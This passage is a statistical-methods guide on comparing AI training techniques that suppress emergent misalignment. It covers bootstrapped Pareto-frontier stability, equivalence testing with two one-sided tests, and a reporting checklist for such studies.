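Each point on a Pareto frontier drawn through average scores is an estimate. If two methods are equally good and their errors in retention and suppression are independent, one will appear to dominate the other by chance in half of all experiments.

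The bootstrap can show how stable a frontier is:

1. Draw setups, or seeds and questions, with replacement, using the same draw for every method.
2. Recalculate the reference models' scores, the normalised scores and the averages.
3. Find which methods are on the frontier.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report how often each method was on it.

Using the same draw for every method keeps the comparison paired. Recalculating the reference scores in each draw accounts for the errors in them too, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* does this for its averages. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar procedure to rank reinforcement learning algorithms on a set of simulated robot-control tasks. They report the probability that each algorithm comes first, second, third and so on, based on 200,000 resamples. They found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said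 to improve on. The comparison here needs the probability that each method is on the frontier, instead of the probability that it comes first.

Suppose method X scores 0.02 higher than method Y on both retention and suppression, and each difference has a standard error of 0.02. If the two errors are independent, X beats Y on both axes in about 71% of resamples. Y is on the frontier in the other 29%, and X is on it in 97%. A plot of only the two averages would show X dominating Y and leave out this uncertainty.

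The method with the strongest suppression will be on the frontier in nearly every resample, even if it loses much of the desired behaviour, so a high percentage can be as uninformative as the frontier itself. Reporting how often each method dominates each of the others avoids this problem. The percentages show how stable the result is under resampling, but they don't correct for any bias from selecting variants or from the judge.

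### Showing that two methods perform alike

Wide confidence intervals make it too easy to claim that two methods do not differ. Riché and colleagues conclude that an inoculation adapter works about as well when its training data come from a different collection than the task data, partly because the two averages lie within each other's confidence intervals. The conclusion is probably right, but noisier measurements would have made it easier to reach by widening the intervals.

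Equivalence testing assumes that a meaningful difference exists unless the data show otherwise. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests (TOST), one in each direction, to see whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

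For example, two methods might have a measured difference of 0.5 points when the equivalence margin is 3 points. If the standard error is 1 point, the 90% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1, which is within the margin, so the methods count as equivalent. If the standard error is 2 points, the interval runs from −2.8 to 3.8, which extends beyond the margin. An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either case, but only the first case supports the claim that the methods perform alike.

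*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (ICML 2026) applies this test with a margin of 3 points. It compares three language models of 6.9 billion parameters, two pretrained on data curated to encourage good behaviour and one on unfiltered data. Inoculation prompting worked equally well on both kinds of model, within the margin, at each of three prompt strengths. The strong prompt cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% across the three models.

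How strict a 3-point margin is depends on the size of the effect. The strong prompt lowered misalignment by 6 to 7 points, so a method two fifths less effective could still fall inside the margin. But the measured reductions differ by less than a point, which is better evidence of similarity than the test alone. For a weaker prompt that lowered misalignment by only 2 points, a 3-point margin couldn't distinguish the full effect from no effect. Researchers should therefore set the margin in advance, as a fraction of the effect they expect.

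### A reporting checklist

A study that compares methods should report:

1. The number of setups, training runs, questions and answers per question for every method, including the baselines.
2. What each error bar lets vary, and whether it shows a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.
3. Intervals that account for several answers to the same question.
4. The judge's accuracy against human labels, measured separately on the answers of each method.
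5. The difference between methods on the same setups and questions, with its interval, and the number of setups each method won.
6. How many variants of each method the researchers tried, and which data they used to choose one.
7. The scores of every run, including failed ones, so that others can repeat the analysis.
8. How often each method stays on the frontier, and how often it dominates each rival, when the data are resampled.
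9. For any claim that two methods perform alike, the margin and the reason for choosing it.
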